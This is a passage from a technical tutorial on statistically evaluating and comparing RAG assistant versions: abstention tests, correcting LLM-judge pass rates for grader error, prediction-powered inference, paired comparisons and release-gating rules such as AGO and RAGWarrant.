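Real systems rarely get an empty context, because a search nearly always returns something. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested how the choice of passages affects abstention by removing the passage with the answer, along with related ones, and supplying ten others. Models correctly abstained 95.0% of the time when the ten were random, but only 74.0% when BM25, a standard keyword search, had chosen them. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding such distractors to the unanswerable questions. Without them, a test's abstention score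 is a poor guide to how a system will behave when the shop's documents cover headphones but not gift cards.

### Questions that need a question back

Some requests call for a clarifying question rather than an answer or an abstention. One user in the competition asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered, and the passages covered several seasons. The winning system listed dates for several of them, which was faithful, but the expected reply was to ask which season the user meant. On the 78 underspecified questions, choosing replies by faithfulness did slightly worse than GLM-4.6 alone (0.367 against 0.381), because the grader sometimes rated a confident reply above a request for clarification. The organisers left these questions out of the ranking.

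*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) gives such questions their own yes-or-no score. A reply passes if it asks for the missing detail. "I can't answer because I don't have your location" fails because it doesn't ask for the location. The discriminator was right on 96.2% of 80 replies. Most of the models tested did badly, usually because they guessed what the user meant. Newer models handled unanswerable questions better than those in the first study, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often declined to answer when they should have.

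### Weights learned from human ratings

A team can fit the weights to a gold set instead of choosing them. The simplest method is a regression that predicts an answer's human rating from its metric scores. It assumes that the ratings measure what the team cares about, that future answers will resemble the rated ones and that there are enough ratings to fit every weight. The first assumption is easy to overlook. For example, a rule fitted to *MTRAG*'s preference data would probably give faithfulness almost no weight, even if the team cares about it.

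The most relevant test is by Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*. They collected about 100 human judgements for each task, on a scale from 1 to 5, of answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the ratings as faithfulness, but for the question-answering tasks the annotators compared each answer with a reference answer, which is correctness in the usual sense. The table shows how selected metrics correlated with the ratings:

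| Metric | Short answers | Long answers | Questions about conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, rating from 0 to 5 | 0.815 | 0.658 | 0.232 | 0.465 |
| Language model, yes or no with its probability | 0.729 | 0.659 | 0.427 | 0.578 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.629 | 0.235 | 0.403 | not listed |
| BERTScore | 0.502 | 0.378 | 0.272 | 0.221 |
| Containment | 0.457 | 0.388 | 0.461 | no matches |
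| Exact match | 0.161 | no matches | 0.052 | no matches |
| Best single metric | 0.815 | 0.659 | 0.461 | 0.578 |
| Learned combination | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.507 | 0.581 |

For summaries, the language model rated each point separately and the table shows the average. No metric was best in every case. Containment, which needs no model, did best on questions about conversations, while the 0-to-5 rating scored 0.815 on short answers but 0.232 on these questions.

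Malin and colleagues combined the metrics with an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each metric and adds the results. The combination raised the best correlation from 0.659 to 0.795 on long answers, but only from 0.815 to 0.820 on short ones and from 0.578 to 0.581 on summaries. Combining metrics can help only if they make different mistakes, and on short answers the language model's rating may already have included most of the information the other metrics could add.

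The gain on long answers is less certain than it looks. Malin and colleagues say they tested the combination on a "blind" subset, but they don't give its size or say how they chose it. If they held out a fifth of 100 judgements, the correlation of 0.795 would be based on 20 answers and have a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.92, which includes the "previous best" of 0.659. The two figures also seem to come from different sets of answers. The "previous best" values are identical to those in the paper's main results, which appear to cover all the judgements, while the combination's values cover only the held-out part. A fair comparison would compute both on the held-out answers.

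The learned weights are another reason for caution. Metrics that compare graphs of the entities and relations in two texts received 37% of the weight on long answers, more than any other group, although none of them correlated with the ratings above 0.26. These graph metrics made up 12 of the 20 metrics in the question-answering test. With so many similar metrics and so few ratings, some will fit the sample by chance. The graph metrics may also add information that the others lack, but only a larger test could distinguish that from chance.

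A team that wants to learn its weights can avoid most of these problems:

1. Start with three or four metrics that measure different things.
2. Split the gold set by question, so that answers to the same question never fall on both sides.
3. Fit the weights on one part and compare the combination with the best single metric on the other part.
4. Repeat with several splits and report the range of the difference.
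5. Keep the single metric if the combination isn't clearly better.

Fitted weights can also be negative. If long answers happened to be worse in the gold set, a metric that rises with length might get a negative weight, and the composite would then penalise any system that wrote more. Requiring weights of at least 0 prevents this but makes the fit slightly worse.

### One number or several

The best argument for publishing separate scores is that a composite hides what went wrong. Elchafei and colleagues could see from their three scores that their replies read well but relied too little on the passages. If they had seen only the composite of 0.324, they would have known only that something was poor. Separate counts by question type showed that nearly a quarter of the competition winner's replies were a fixed sentence. A composite also makes it easy to gain points in ways that users wouldn't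 notice, such as answering more briefly to raise exact match.

However, someone eventually has to choose a system, and people who see five separate scores will combine them anyway. They may do it in their heads after seeing which system did best on each metric, then describe the metric that favors their choice as the important one. Fixing a formula in advance prevents that. A single score also helps competitions, which need a ranking, and operators who monitor a system every day and may not have time to read a table.

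This is a good argument for having a rule, but a report should still show the separate scores, which take up only a few more columns. It should also include the rates of correct and unnecessary abstention, because no average of the other scores can replace them. In the composite, a gate is the natural choice for anything the operator would refuse to trade, and a weighted mean is the easiest way to combine the rest, since anyone can see how much each point counts. If the shop won't accept a faithfulness below 0.85, however correct the answers are, it should reject S2 for that reason, even though S2 has the higher harmonic mean. If it has no such minimum, the plain means of 0.727 and 0.730 are too close to justify choosing either system.

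## Deciding between versions from imperfect scores

Suppose the shop has built a new version of its returns assistant. The shop's LLM discriminator passes 85% of the new version's answers as faithful and 80% of the old version's. The discriminator makes mistakes, so the true gap in faithfulness could be larger, smaller or reversed. Before releasing the new version, the shop needs to correct for those mistakes and estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

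### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

The correction uses two error rates from the gold set. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. (Papers that treat a failure as the thing to detect swap the two terms.) If θ is the true share of good answers, the grader passes most of those and some of the bad ones:

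observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a grader sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60, the new version's true rate is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, and the old version's is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73. The gap grows from 5 points to 9 because the grader passes 40% of bad answers, and the old version has more of them. The larger gap isn't stronger evidence, because dividing by 0.55 increases its random error by the same factor.

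*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate overestimates the true rate when the true rate is low and underestimates it when the true rate is high. For the shop's grader, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 0.89.

The formula works only if the grader beats random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. The formula can also give impossible results. If the shop's observed rate were 0.97, its estimated true rate would be 1.04, which suggests that the error rates are wrong for these answers or that the sample is too small.

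A low reported failure rate is almost meaningless if the grader misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a transaction-agent grader that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a grader reports failures in 2% of answers and never fails a good answer, the true failure rate is 10%. If it instead fails 2% of good answers, the true rate could be zero. The paper also warns that the error rates must use the same unit as the rate they correct. A team can't use error rates for single claims to correct a pass rate for whole answers.

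### How large the gold set must be

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the graded sample and the gold set are limited. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n graded answers, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and the gold set has m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones. With 1,000 graded answers and a gold set of 100 good and 100 bad, the new version's rate is 0.82, with a 95% interval of ± 0.08. The interval widens to ± 0.14 if the gold set has only 30 of each.

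When the observed rate is low, a single label can change the corrected rate substantially. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. It was correct on 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of the 94 labelled dissimilar. If it then classified 5% of a large set as similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, but with one fewer mistake on the dissimilar pairs it would be 3.4%.

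The corrected estimate can also be less precise than one from human labels alone. If people labelled 200 random answers from the new version, the interval would be ±0.05, narrower than the ±0.08 above. Lee and colleagues worked out when corrected machine grades are better than human labels alone, assuming a very large graded sample and a fixed number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when the true rate is 50%, 0.89 when it is 80% and 0.93 when it is 90%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

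### When the grader treats two versions differently

The 9-point gap is based on the assumption that the grader has the same error rates on both versions, which may not hold if the versions' writing styles differ. If specificity is 0.60 for the new version but 0.80 for the old one, the old version's true rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, and the gap falls to 2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which the correction made matters much worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded them. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points.

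| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The grader's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction, but separate rates for each model gave an interval too wide to use.

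Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out sharing a correction, but a difference near zero doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The shop should therefore label some answers from each version. If J is low for either, making a weaker claim is better than trying other formulas until one gives a clear result.

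### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the average error of the machine grades on a small human-labelled sample, then subtracts it from the average machine grade. Suppose the grader passes 85% of 1,000 answers from the new version. People label another 100 random answers and pass 83, while the grader passes 87 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate is 4 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81.

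A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight the machine grades deserve:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the grader. The software picks the λ that should give the narrowest interval. For the shop's grader, λ is about 0.58, so the estimate is 0.83 − 0.58 × 0.02 = 0.82.

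Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the plain method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction, and that the tuned method is more precise still. Their formulas give these 95% intervals for a true rate of 0.82, with 100 random human labels and 1,000 machine grades:

| Method | Specificity 0.60 | Specificity 0.95 |
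|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±11.0 points | ±5.5 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±6.9 points | ±5.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 points | ±4.5 points |

Sensitivity is 0.95 in both columns. With the tuned method, the 1,000 grades are worth about 47 extra human labels if the grader is weak and about 186 if it is good. Improving the grader therefore helps far more than running a weak one on more answers.

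Real graders may add even less. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for 10% of each set (41 to 49 comparisons). The tuned method's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity and specificity correction. But an ordinary interval from the human labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the machine grades apparently added nothing. The graders were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

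Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample with the same mix of good and bad answers as the large one. Suppose the shop used its gold set of 100 good and 100 bad answers instead of a random sample. The grader would pass 67.5% of them and people 50%, so the method would subtract 17.5 points and put the new version at 0.675 instead of 0.82. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity correction remains unbiased with such a gold set, as long as the grader passes good answers at the same rate there as in live traffic, and likewise for bad answers. A gold set full of borderline cases would also break that condition.

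People can also bias the sample by using earlier results to choose what to label. Most of these methods assume they don't, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that keeps labelling until the new version looks better needs a method designed for that.

On Fiedler's biology questions, the tuned method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead. It estimated 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which excludes the true lead of 4.8.

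### ARES

The best-known use of prediction-powered inference in RAG is ARES, a tool that Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ARES*. It works in three stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the operator's documents, including deliberately wrong answers and mismatched passages.
2. ARES trains three small classifiers on them, one each for the relevance of the passages, the faithfulness of the answer and its relevance to the question.
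3. The classifiers grade each RAG system's answers, and prediction-powered inference corrects the averages using human labels.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried gold sets of 25 to 400 examples and concluded that at least 150 were necessary. In their main test, they built nine mock systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. Their method, ARES, used 300 human labels in total and ranked the systems better than labelling 150 answers from each, which would have taken 1,350 labels. Its Kendall's tau was 0.08 higher on average. ARES needs fewer labels because it uses one set for all nine systems, so it relies on the classifiers making similar errors on each system.

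The faithfulness test was smaller, covering two sets of real answers. ARES estimated that 47.8% of answers in the first set and 83.5% in the second were faithful, while the true shares were 45.8% and 85.9%. Its classifier was right on only 62.5% of individual answers in the first set, so a classifier that grades individual answers poorly can still contribute to a good estimate of the average. However, ARES also used 200 human labels for each set, and human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers would typically give about as close an estimate on their own.

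The classifiers did badly on data very different from their training data. One trained on English questions ranked mock systems in other languages with a tau of only 0.33.

### Comparing versions on the same questions

Some questions are hard for any version. If both versions answer the same questions, the comparison can remove that shared difficulty. Suppose people judge both versions' answers to 400 questions:

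| | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version passes | 296 | 32 |
| New version fails | 12 | 60 |

The new version passes 328 questions and the old one 308, a gap of 5 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives an interval from −0.6 to 10.6 points, which includes no difference. The paired calculation uses only the questions on which the versions differ:

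standard error = √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n]

With b = 32, c = 12, n = 400 and d = 0.05, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval runs from 1.8 to 8.2 points. Without pairing, the shop would need about three times as many questions for the same precision.

If a grader supplied the verdicts, the interval must also include the uncertainty in its error rates. A bootstrap can do this:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and keep both versions' verdicts on each question together.
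2. Redraw each version's gold set in the same way.
3. Correct both pass rates and record the gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

Related answers should stay together in the redraw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redrew its 82 papers rather than its 65,704 pairs of comments, because comments on the same paper aren't independent. If several of the shop's questions came from one conversation, they would also need to be redrawn together.

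### More questions or more runs

A team can use a fixed budget to test more questions or to repeat each question. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared these options for systems that plan their own searches. They measured how much a system improved when it could read earlier search results before writing its next query, using multi-step questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each design used about 34 million model tokens.

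| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error (points of token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five answers per search. The variance formula explains why:

variance = σ_Q²/Q + σ_T²/(Q × T) + σ_R²/(Q × T × R)

Q, T and R are the numbers of questions, search runs and answers, and each σ² measures how much the difference between the two systems varies at that level. Adding questions shrinks all three terms, while adding answers shrinks only the last.

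Even the best design gave an inconclusive result. The improvement was 1.66 points, but the interval, from −0.27 to 3.65, included zero. If the estimate stayed the same, it would take about 660 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%. The standard error barely changed (2.38 instead of 2.36) because most of the uncertainty came from other sources.

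The ranking of the designs depends on what a team pays for. The design with 446 questions needed 5,435 search requests, against 2,128 for the one with 174, and once Ning and colleagues counted fees, they couldn't tell which gave more precision for the money. Their questions came with reference answers, but a team that has to write its own pays for each new question, which makes repeated runs relatively cheaper. The study covers one comparison of search methods and one family of models.

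Repeated runs show whether a user can rely on the system every time. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran 739 questions ten times each through a documentation assistant at Adobe. The assistant found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions, but every time for only 50.9%. A single run of each question would have given an average near 61.5% without showing that the assistant succeeded only sometimes on nearly a fifth of the questions. In 185 pairs of runs, the assistant retrieved its evidence in the same way but made directly contradictory claims.

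The shop could run every question once to compare the versions, then repeat a random subset ten times to check consistency.

### The RAT's model of retrieval and abstention

Two versions can have the same pass rate and behave very differently when retrieval fails. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, model this with three yes-or-no facts about each reply: whether the context contained everything necessary (R), whether the system abstained (A) and whether the answer was correct (T). The model follows the order of the pipeline:

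P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

It has five unknown probabilities: successful retrieval, abstention after failed retrieval, abstention after successful retrieval, a correct answer when the system answers after failed retrieval, and a correct answer when it answers after successful retrieval. A reply counts as good behaviour if the system abstains after failed retrieval or answers correctly after successful retrieval.

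Three small models answered the same 10,000 Natural Questions queries with the same retriever, which succeeded 34.7% of the time:

| Model | Correct answers | Abstains when retrieval fails | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

For Qwen, abstaining after failed retrieval contributes 0.653 × 0.513 = 0.335. Answering correctly after successful retrieval contributes 0.347 × 0.940 × 0.494 = 0.161, where 0.940 is the share of those questions it answered, for a total of 0.496. Apertus gives nearly as many correct answers but almost never abstains when retrieval fails.

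The strict definition counts a correct answer as bad behaviour if retrieval misses any passage the dataset lists as relevant, even if another retrieved passage supports the answer.

The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possible values for each probability and narrows that range as labels arrive. If nobody has labelled whether retrieval succeeded for a question, the model averages over both possibilities instead of discarding the question. It also gives an interval for the rate of good behaviour, which combines several uncertain quantities.

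Von Däniken and colleagues used this to work out which human labels are most useful. A program can detect a standard abstention, so only retrieval and correctness need human labels. Retrieval labels are better for estimating good behaviour. Once the retrieval label is known, an evaluator needs the correctness label only if retrieval succeeded and the system answered. For Qwen on HotpotQA, labelling only retrieval gave 66% of the information from labelling both, while labelling only correctness gave 29%. Correctness labels were better for estimating the share of correct answers.

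Adding machine grades to the model helped little. Combining 5,000 grades from GPT-4o-mini with 200 human-labelled replies narrowed the interval for good behaviour from 9.4 to 8.0 points and left the average error almost unchanged. The grader passed 43% of Apertus's wrong answers. For the share of correct answers, the machine grades narrowed the interval only as much as about 35 extra human labels would have. This is consistent with the small gain from a weak grader in prediction-powered inference.

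### The AGO release rule

An estimate with an interval still doesn't settle whether to release a version. AGO, the release tool whose low-cost grader did so badly on RAGBench, has an explicit rule for this. Zeloni and colleagues give it four outcomes:

| Outcome | For one question | For the whole version |
|---|---|---|
| Block | a blocking check fails | any question is blocked |
| Not evaluable | no check returned a result | no question could be evaluated |
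| Manual review | another check that counts fails | any question needs review or couldn't be evaluated |
| Promote | every check that counts passes | every question passes |

The team decides whether a failed check blocks the release, triggers a review or only appears in the report. Some failures always block the release, including leaked personal data, a forbidden phrase, a missing required passage and the wrong version of a source.

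AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass or as a score of 0. If the grader returns text instead of a number, or a score clearly outside the range from 0 to 1, AGO records an error and sends the question to a person. A 0 would look the same as the score for a terrible answer, and leaving the question out could make the average look good even though the grader is broken.

This part of the rule will rarely promote a version by itself. If every answer is good but each question has a 2% chance of a false alarm, only 13% of versions tested on 100 questions would avoid review or a block. That may be acceptable because Zeloni and colleagues intend AGO to direct people's attention, but it won't suit a team that expects automatic releases.

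A separate statistical check compares the new version with the old one. For each group of questions, it starts by treating all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k passes in n questions, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution, Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which is the standard result for pass-or-fail data and gives the beta-binomial model its name. AGO draws many possible rates for each version, weights the groups and computes

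ρ = P(new rate < old rate − 0.03)

ρ is the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse. AGO blocks the release if ρ is at least 0.80 and sends it to review if ρ is at least 0.50, or 0.40 under a stricter "decision-grade" setting.

Suppose the old version passes 45 of 50 questions and the new one passes 44. The drop is 2 points, so a simple rule that allows a measured drop of up to 3 points promotes the new version. But ρ is about 0.43, because 50 questions are too few to rule out a larger drop. The stricter setting sends the new version to a person, while the default promotes it.

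Zeloni and colleagues simulated the statistical check 1,000 times for each scenario and test size. The old version's true pass rates were 90%, 85% and 80% in three groups of questions, and the new version was 5 points worse, equal or 5 points better in all three. These are the shares of new versions promoted by the simple rule and by AGO's stricter setting:

| Questions | Worse: simple, AGO | Equal: simple, AGO | Better: simple, AGO |
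|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8%, 33.0% | 59.7%, 51.4% | 76.7%, 71.5% |
| 100 | 38.4%, 29.9% | 76.6%, 70.0% | 97.7%, 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3%, 22.2% | 82.1%, 76.2% | 99.8%, 99.4% |

Across all five test sizes, AGO promoted 22% to 35% of the worsened versions, while the simple rule promoted 29% to 42%. But AGO also raised more false alarms, holding back 24% to 49% of the unchanged versions, compared with 18% to 44% for the simple rule.

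Most of the improvement comes from the stricter threshold rather than from the beta distributions. With 100 questions, a threshold of 0.40 works much like a simple rule that tolerates a drop of about 2 points instead of 3. At the default threshold of 0.50, AGO behaves much like the simple rule and did no better, promoting 30% to 44% of the worsened versions.

The larger problem is that the test is too small. Even with 200 questions, more than a fifth of the versions that were 5 points worse passed. Under the same assumptions, reducing that to 5% would take roughly 1,300 questions. The simulation generated the two versions' results independently, and AGO analyses them as independent even when both versions answer the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as cautious and list a paired comparison as future work. A paired comparison would probably help more than adjusting the thresholds.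 The simulation also assumed that every verdict was correct, so a grader that favoured the new version would let more bad releases through.

### Requiring proof that quality held up

Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, put the burden of proof on the new version. AGO's statistical check promotes a version unless there is enough evidence of a decline. RAGWarrant, an open-source tool, promotes one only if there is enough evidence that quality didn't decline much. The new version must meet three conditions:

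- it passes every hard gate, such as security, a known source for the data and no leaked test questions;
- the lower end of the interval for its change in quality is no worse than −δ, where δ is a loss the team accepted in advance;
- the upper end of the interval for its change in cost or in response time is below zero, so at least one has clearly improved.

For the version that passed 44 of 50 questions, an unpaired interval runs from about −14 to +10 points. With δ set at 3 points, RAGWarrant would classify the result as inconclusive. The paired test on 400 questions has an interval from 1.8 to 8.2 points, which would easily meet the quality condition.

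The third condition is odd if taken literally, since it rules out a version that is clearly more faithful but costs the same. It suits a team looking for savings. The shop should add an alternative condition that allows a clear gain in quality at an acceptable cost.

RAGWarrant also has four outcomes, but they separate problems that AGO combines. "Block" means that nobody can judge the version safely, for example because its data has no known source. "Reject" means that the evidence favours the old version, and "inconclusive" means that more evidence could settle the matter. AGO sends all uncertain results to manual review, which gives the reviewer less idea of what to do next.

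A gain on one measure can't offset a failure on another, as with a gate in a composite score. Gupta and colleagues' comparison at Adobe shows why this matters. Letting the assistant plan its own searches raised the completeness of its answers by 22.6 points but lowered the share of claims that the documents supported by 12.8. Correctness fell by 1.9 points and successful retrieval by 0.3. The plain average of the four rose by 1.9 points, so a rule based on that average would have favoured the new design. A rule with a 3-point limit on lost faithfulness would have refused it. (GPT-4o graded all but the retrieval score, and nobody checked its grades against people's.)

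Krueger and colleagues report that the tool similarly refused a new configuration on HotpotQA, which saved resources but lowered answer quality by more than the limit. On CRAG, the tool chose a configuration that used fewer resources with equal quality, but related gains proved unstable. They don't claim that the tool is ready for production. Unlike the AGO simulation, their paper doesn't report how often the tool would promote a worse version or refuse a good one.

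Small tests are much less useful when the shop requires proof. Suppose two versions are equally good and differ on 11% of questions, as in the paired example. With a 3-point limit, the shop would need about 470 questions just to have a 50% chance of meeting the quality condition. If it has only 100, it can collect more, set a wider limit before seeing the results, or keep the old version.
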